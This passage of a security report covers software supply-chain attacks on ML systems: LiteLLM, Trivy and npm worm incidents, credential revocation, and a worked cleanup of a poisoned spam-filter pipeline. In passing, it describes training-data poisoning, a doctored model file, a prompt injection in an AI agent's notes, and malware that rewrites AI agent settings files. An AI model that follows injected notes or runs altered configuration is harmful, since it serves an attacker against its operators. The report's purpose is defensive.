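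A waiting period gives security companies time to examine new packages, which they do whether or not ordinary users install them. In October, the first report came from researchers at one such company, Upwind. The March attack, however, came to light because Callum McMahon's computer crashed, and attacks like it may go unnoticed if everyone waits. Waiting is also less useful against malware that the security companies' tools don't recognise, since the package will look just as harmless after a week.

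A waiting period before installing new releases has to cover every route by which software enters the company. A delay in the Python installer does not affect a server that fetches the "latest" container image each time it restarts.

### The cost of delaying a security fix

The main argument against waiting to update is that a new version may fix a flaw that attackers are about to use. For example, Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet. Hundreds had a flaw that let anyone open a session with a made-up token. Another flaw let a logged-in user run code with full control of the machine.

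Updating fixes flaws like these, but not every weakness Shriki found. Almost one server in ten had no login check or still accepted the default master key. Updating doesn't replace that key, so these servers needed fixing even if their owners installed updates promptly.

Attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw after its fix appears. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain that anyone can ask an AI model to compare the old and new code and work out what the developers fixed. LiteLLM therefore assumes that attacks begin when it releases a fix rather than when it publishes the security advisory.

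On 6 October LiteLLM finished fixing a critical flaw that let an outsider become an administrator of some paying customers' servers. It gave those customers the fix privately before publishing it on 27 October. A customer who missed the private release and then waited seven days to install the public one would have stayed vulnerable until 3 November, while attackers could study the fix.

Private releases give customers time to update, but they have drawbacks. LiteLLM had to build and test every release twice, and the private period lasted a week longer than planned because it was hard to reach all the customers. That flaw affected only paying customers. If LiteLLM handles a flaw in the free version the same way, free users may have to wait weeks for the fix. Dholakia and Jaffer write that the company is considering how to include them.

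Urgency can also weaken a publisher's own controls, as it did when LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October.

The email provider could sensibly wait two or three days before installing ordinary updates. That delay would have avoided every short-lived release described here, with some margin for a weekend. The provider could still install a security fix the same day if it repairs a serious flaw in a program that outsiders can reach.

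Automatically exempting anything labelled as a fix would be a mistake, because an attacker can write the label. Ultralytics released version 8.3.42 as the fix for the malicious 8.3.41, but it contained the same malware. An engineer should check that the flaw is real, compare the new package with its source code and try it on a machine without valuable credentials. If that takes a day, blocking outside access to the server in the meantime removes much of the danger.

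Waiting is also less risky than it might seem, because many companies install fixes months late anyway. When CISA set its three-day deadline for Ray's browser flaw in August 2026, the fixed version was already nine months old. An agency that waited a week before every upgrade could have installed it the previous November.

### Government guidance

CISA, the NSA and their partners recommend most of these controls in several documents. The NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to use signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each artifact, and to keep models, parameters, configurations, data and tests under version control, with limits on who can change them. This advice covers the configuration files in the conjunctive poisoning attack as well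 as the weights.

Most of the same agencies published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It recommends recording where training data came from, checking its hashes and signing each approved revision. It also discusses the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, including edits timed to be included in a scheduled copy of Wikipedia. For the email provider, signing the collected reports would reveal changes an attacker made to them in storage, but not the false reports that the 300 accounts submitted through the proper button, because the collector would sign those too.

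In September 2025, CISA, the NSA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries published a joint statement encouraging organisations to produce software bills of materials and use them to find vulnerable components. The statement covers software in general, so a company that follows it still has to decide how to list its datasets and models.

This guidance is sound, but a company could follow the advice on signatures and still install a release like LiteLLM 1.107.0, because the signature would be valid and the origin would look right. To reject the release, the company would also need a pinned hash, a waiting period or a comparison with the public source.

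## Finding and removing a persistent attacker

Pinning and waiting periods can keep malicious files out, but they don't remove an attacker who is already inside. To do that, engineers must find every place from which the attacker's task can restart, and close them in an order that doesn't let the attacker reopen one while the engineers are working on another. Aqua Security, which makes the Trivy scanner, replaced its credentials on 1 March 2026 after an intrusion, but the attacker returned twice that month. The first return exposed LiteLLM's publishing token.

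### Listing everything that runs by itself

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends automatically updated inventories of hardware, software, services and data. A scheduled job doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so a company also needs a list of its recurring jobs and an approved record to compare it with. The record can be a file that nobody can change without a second person's review. For each job, it should give the schedule, the command, the hash of the code or container image, the identity the job uses and the engineer responsible.

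For the email provider, the comparison might look like this:

| What to list | What the approved record contains | A mismatch to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Timers on each machine | The collector, hourly scoring and the morning agent | A second timer on one mail server |
| Job definitions on the cluster | One nightly retraining job and its image's hash | The same job name with a different image |
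| Workflows on every branch | One release workflow | A "security check" on an old branch |
| Runners | Only those the hosting service supplies | An engineer's laptop registered as a runner |
| Agent tasks and instruction files | One morning summary | A new task or a rewritten file |
| Tokens and app authorisations | One token per job, with an expiry date | A two-year-old token that never expires |

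The comparison has to cover contents as well as names, because an attacker can change the script that an approved timer runs. Commit authors and dates are poor evidence. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* examined 808 commits from a worm that spread through GitHub repositories in June 2026. All but three carried the real maintainer's name, and some had dates as early as 2013.

Some malicious code starts without a timer or workflow. LiteLLM's October malware ran whenever Python started, and other malware uses the settings of code editors and AI agents. A May 2026 campaign against npm packages altered settings files for VS Code and Claude Code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. These settings files also belong in the inventory.

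Registries need the same check. Jeremy (2026) noted on an open-source security mailing list that two malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub had no matching release or tag on GitHub. Anyone comparing the two sites could have found them without analysing any code.

The provider should run the comparison from a separate machine with read-only access, since malware on a server can falsify what the server reports. The comparison should also cover machines that seem unaffected. If the first approved record is copied from a compromised system, it will list the attacker's jobs as approved, so an engineer should be able to explain what each entry does.

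### Signals between comparisons

An attacker who adds a job just after a comparison can run it until the next comparison, so engineers also need alerts. Alerts are hard to design for build systems. SentinelOne's *Living Off the Pipeline* points out that ordinary builds download packages, run scripts and open network connections, just as malware does. In one case, attackers added a harmless-looking build configuration to a company's TeamCity server and went undetected for more than a year.

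Outgoing traffic is easiest to judge when each job has a short list of expected destinations. The spam filter's training job, for example, needs only storage, the container registry and the package registries. Ordinary changes still cause false alarms, for instance when a new package downloads a data file during installation. Traffic alerts can also miss theft through an approved service, as in the Gheist campaign.

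Computing bills can reveal miners, but small jobs are hard to notice in the total. Suppose the provider rented a graphics machine for $3 an hour and trained for two hours a night, at a cost of about $180 a month. A hidden job of the same length would double that cost but add less than 2 per cent to a monthly cloud bill of $10,000. Comparing the hours used with the hours scheduled would reveal the job sooner, although an engineer's experiment can cause the same increase.

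Attackers may also delete the records of their runs, as in wfx-loot. If the provider copies each record to separate storage when a run starts, it can detect a later deletion. But engineers sometimes delete failed runs, and hosting services remove old records automatically. A record that disappears within minutes is much more suspicious than one that disappears after three months.

Alerts on changes to approval rules should cause few false alarms because teams seldom change these rules. LiteLLM would still have had a false alarm in October, when it relaxed its own release rule. Someone should phone the owner of the account that made the change, since an attacker who controls the account may see messages sent through it.

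New runners should also trigger an alert, but a company that uses disposable runners on its own hardware may register one for every job. The alert rule has to check who started the runner and from which image, or engineers will soon ignore the alerts.

### Limits on what a job can do

A stolen short-lived credential is useless once it expires, but malicious code inside the job can take a new one each time the job runs. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, an npm worm that appeared in August 2026 could extract temporary credentials from the memory of GitHub runners. In a May 2026 campaign, malware in the release workflow of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, exchanged the workflow's identity token for permission to publish. Akamai notes that this campaign, unlike the worm's earlier waves, did not begin with a stolen credential.

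Giving each job its own identity limits what one hijacked job can reach. The collector could add reports but not delete old ones, and the training job could read reports but not publish models. Separate identities also make a clean-up less disruptive, because revoking a key shared by five jobs stops all five.

The provider can also require approval for job definitions by configuring Kubernetes to reject any new definition whose hash is not in the approved record. This would stop a planted CronJob even if the attacker had permission to create one, provided the attacker's token couldn't change the record or turn off the check.

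Blocking unexpected outgoing connections would be more effective than only alerting an engineer to them. For example, a ShadowRay timer could not have downloaded its script from a blocked address. If the training job has to install packages, the provider can keep an internal copy of the approved ones and block the public registries and GitHub too.

Discarding a machine after each job removes timers and background programs on its disk, but not anything the next machine loads from elsewhere, such as a poisoned cache or an altered container image. It also can't recover secrets stolen during the job. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 machines compromised by the November 2025 version of Shai-Hulud and found that 59 per cent were build runners, not personal computers.

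### How long leaked credentials keep working

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retests old ones each year. In January 2026, more than 64 per cent of the credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). A year earlier the figure was nearly 70 per cent, so owners disabled only about one in twelve of the remaining credentials during 2025.

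In GitGuardian's sample, 66 per cent of credentials from 2023 still worked, compared with 70 per cent from 2024 and 77 per cent from 2025. Most owners who revoke a leaked credential therefore seem to do so fairly soon, while others may leave it working for years. One heading in the report applies the 64 per cent to all secrets leaked in 2022, which is too broad because the sample contains only credentials that GitGuardian could test and had found working.

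Verizon's 2025 breach report gives a much shorter time, a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked on GitHub, based on 141 cases that GitGuardian cites. The two findings are compatible if Verizon counted only leaks that somebody eventually fixed, because including the rest would make the median much longer.

Organisations don't always revoke stolen credentials quickly, even when the attack is public. Cabra's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* linked data stolen by the November 2025 worm to 1,195 organisations. Some of these organisations' cloud and build credentials still worked more than 72 hours after the attack became public.

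Owners often leave credentials alone because replacing them can break a working system, while leaving them has no immediate visible effect. On the machines hit by that worm, each working credential appeared in about eight places, so an engineer who updates only seven of them may cause an outage.

### Clean-ups that missed something

In late February 2026, an attacker took a privileged token from Trivy's build automation. Aqua Security replaced credentials on 1 March, but acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the replacement was incomplete. On 19 March the attacker used credentials that were still valid to publish malicious versions of Trivy. Aqua contained that attack in about three hours, but on 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious images and made internal repositories public.

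How the attacker kept access after 1 March is less certain. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), Aqua replaced the credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once, and during that time the attacker could have used an old token to steal new ones. BoostSecurity's early analysis, *20 Days Later* (2026), says the attacker very likely reused the original stolen token and suggests that nobody had replaced it.

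Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking every credential at the same time, before issuing replacements. This would close the gap that OSV describes, but it would not help if the original token was missing from Aqua's list. A credential inventory therefore has to come first.

Rebuilding a computer doesn't revoke its tokens either. In *Miasma worm, Part 2*, Florescu (2026) describes rebuilding both his computers from scratch in mid-May. On 3 June, the Miasma worm planted malware in his repositories using a GitHub token he had created in January. SafeDep explains that GitHub can group several tokens under one app authorisation. Revoking one token leaves the others working, so the owner has to revoke the whole authorisation.

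SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories on 5 June and checked them again six days later. Of these, 86 still contained the malware, 21 were clean, and 16 were no longer publicly available. Some owners had cleaned only the main branch. The team behind MeterSphere, a testing platform, cleaned its main branch on 8 June, but three other branches still contained the malware on 11 June.

SafeDep says almost all the clean repositories had a security team behind them. But its examples include five from Florescu's personal account, which he cleaned in an afternoon once he could log in. Knowing to check every branch may matter as much as having a security team.

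Infected packages can also remain in places that a public clean-up doesn't reach. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* found that the November 2025 worm persisted in companies' private registries and editor extensions for weeks after the main outbreak was under control.

### Cleaning up the spam filter

Suppose that at 10:10, the email provider's daily comparison finds an unapproved timer on a mail server, set to run at twenty past each hour. The nightly training job is also using the wrong container image, an old branch contains an unknown workflow, and the newest model in the registry didn't come from any recorded release. The attacker has probably copied the publishing token and the collector's storage key.

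Some malware is designed to do damage when engineers revoke stolen tokens, which may be their first instinct. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, describes malware from May 2026 that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it didn't. Infinum told its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop processes, then scanned all its computers centrally and found no infection.

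The August npm worm had a similar trap, but its attacker could change the command it would run. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, recommends disconnecting an infected machine from the network before revoking the token. The trap runs its command only when GitHub rejects the token, and a disconnected machine never receives that rejection.

The provider therefore warns its staff and, at 10:15, disconnects the graphics machines and the collector's server. It leaves them switched on, because turning them off would erase the evidence in their memory. The mail servers have to keep delivering mail, so the engineers allow mail traffic and block all other connections to and from those servers. They also lock the model registry so that nobody can publish to it.

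Before changing anything else, the engineers copy the machines' memory, running containers, job definitions, run records and every branch of the repository. Without this evidence, they might not learn when the attack began or which saved model is clean. Some of it may not last. The August worm's monitor, for example, deleted itself after 24 hours, along with a record of when it had started. But a long investigation gives the attacker time to reach other systems, so the engineers make full disk copies later.

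At 10:55, before the next scoring run, they stop the schedulers: cron, the systemd timers, the CronJob, the workflows, the deployment program and the morning agent. They suspend the CronJob instead of deleting it, because deletion would also remove the containers it had started, which they still need as evidence. If they forgot to suspend it, it would run the altered image at one in the morning, perhaps on a machine they had just rebuilt.

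Once a scan has covered every laptop, the engineers revoke all the tokens, storage keys, service accounts, app authorisations, logged-in sessions and runner registrations the attacker could have reached. They revoke them together and don't issue replacements yet. Skipping this step would let the attacker return from a computer elsewhere. The scan comes first because revoking a token at 10:11 could have set off a trap on a machine that was still online. LiteLLM went further in October and removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation.

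Marinho puts revocation later, after engineers have removed the malware. That is safer if they may have missed an infected laptop, but the attacker's copies of the tokens keep working until then. Locking the registry reduces the danger without making GitHub reject any tokens. If scanning the laptops would take days, the provider should probably revoke the most powerful tokens anyway. It can restore an engineer's files from a backup, so losing them is less serious than letting an attacker copy customers' mail, which can't be undone.

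On Tuesday afternoon, the engineers finish copying the disks, wipe the affected machines and rebuild them from a trusted system image and the approved job definitions. Marinho advises rebuilding build runners instead of cleaning them because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete. Deleting only the timer would leave in place anything the engineers hadn't found. The engineers also make a new training image, empty the build cache and any internal package store, and remove the malicious workflow from every branch. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. If the engineers had rebuilt the machines before cutting off the identities, the attacker could have used an old token to plant the workflow again.

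The engineers then create new credentials on a newly installed computer, because malware on an infected laptop could copy each one as it was created. They wait until after the rebuild because the altered training image could otherwise read the new credentials during its next run. If they left an old key active because one job still needed it, the attacker's copy would keep working too. They also test the old credentials to confirm that they fail, as Cline now does.

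The registry still contains the doctored model. If the mail servers restarted now, they would load it, and any code in the file could use their new credentials. The engineers keep a copy as evidence, delete the registry version and restore the last clean model. They will retrain after removing the false reports, using the rollback options described for poisoned data. Retraining on Tuesday night with the old image could have produced another compromised model, which the engineers might have mistaken for the fix because of its newer version number.

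Finally, the engineers restart the jobs one at a time. Scoring comes first, at 17:00 on Wednesday, because customers need it most. The collector follows on Thursday morning and retraining that night. Automatic release and deployment resume on Friday night, and the agent restarts on Monday with empty notes. Before starting the next job, the engineers watch at least one full run of the current one and compare its connections and output with the approved record. If they restarted everything together and saw a strange connection at 01:05, it could have come from at least two jobs, because the collector and the training job would both be running.

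### What this costs

In the example, 31 hours pass between the last scoring run on Tuesday and the first on Wednesday. At 50,000 an hour, about 1.55 million messages reach customers' inboxes without a spam check. The next run can move the spam out, but some customers will already have opened it. Keeping an older clean model and a spare server ready would shorten the gap.

A hosting service can further delay cleanup by suspending the victim's account. GitHub suspended Florescu's account on 4 June, after the worm had used it, and restored it on 8 June. During those four days, he couldn't remove the malware from his repositories. He now keeps copies of them on two other services.

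The provider also loses some legitimate data in the cleanup. Discarding suspect spam reports can remove genuine ones, and emptying the agent's notes deletes useful observations along with the injection. Removing malicious code from a repository can also delete legitimate work. Florescu reset each infected branch to the commit before the malware, because an ordinary revert would have left the malicious file in the history. Such a reset also removes any genuine commits made after the malware, unless an engineer adds them back.

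Preventive controls cause delays even when there is no attack. If an engineer has to approve every model, a model that finishes training at three each morning may wait until nine, leaving customers with the previous version for six more hours. Requiring approval only for changes to job definitions would avoid this delay, because the definitions change much less often than the model. The provider would still depend on automatic tests to catch a model trained on poisoned data.
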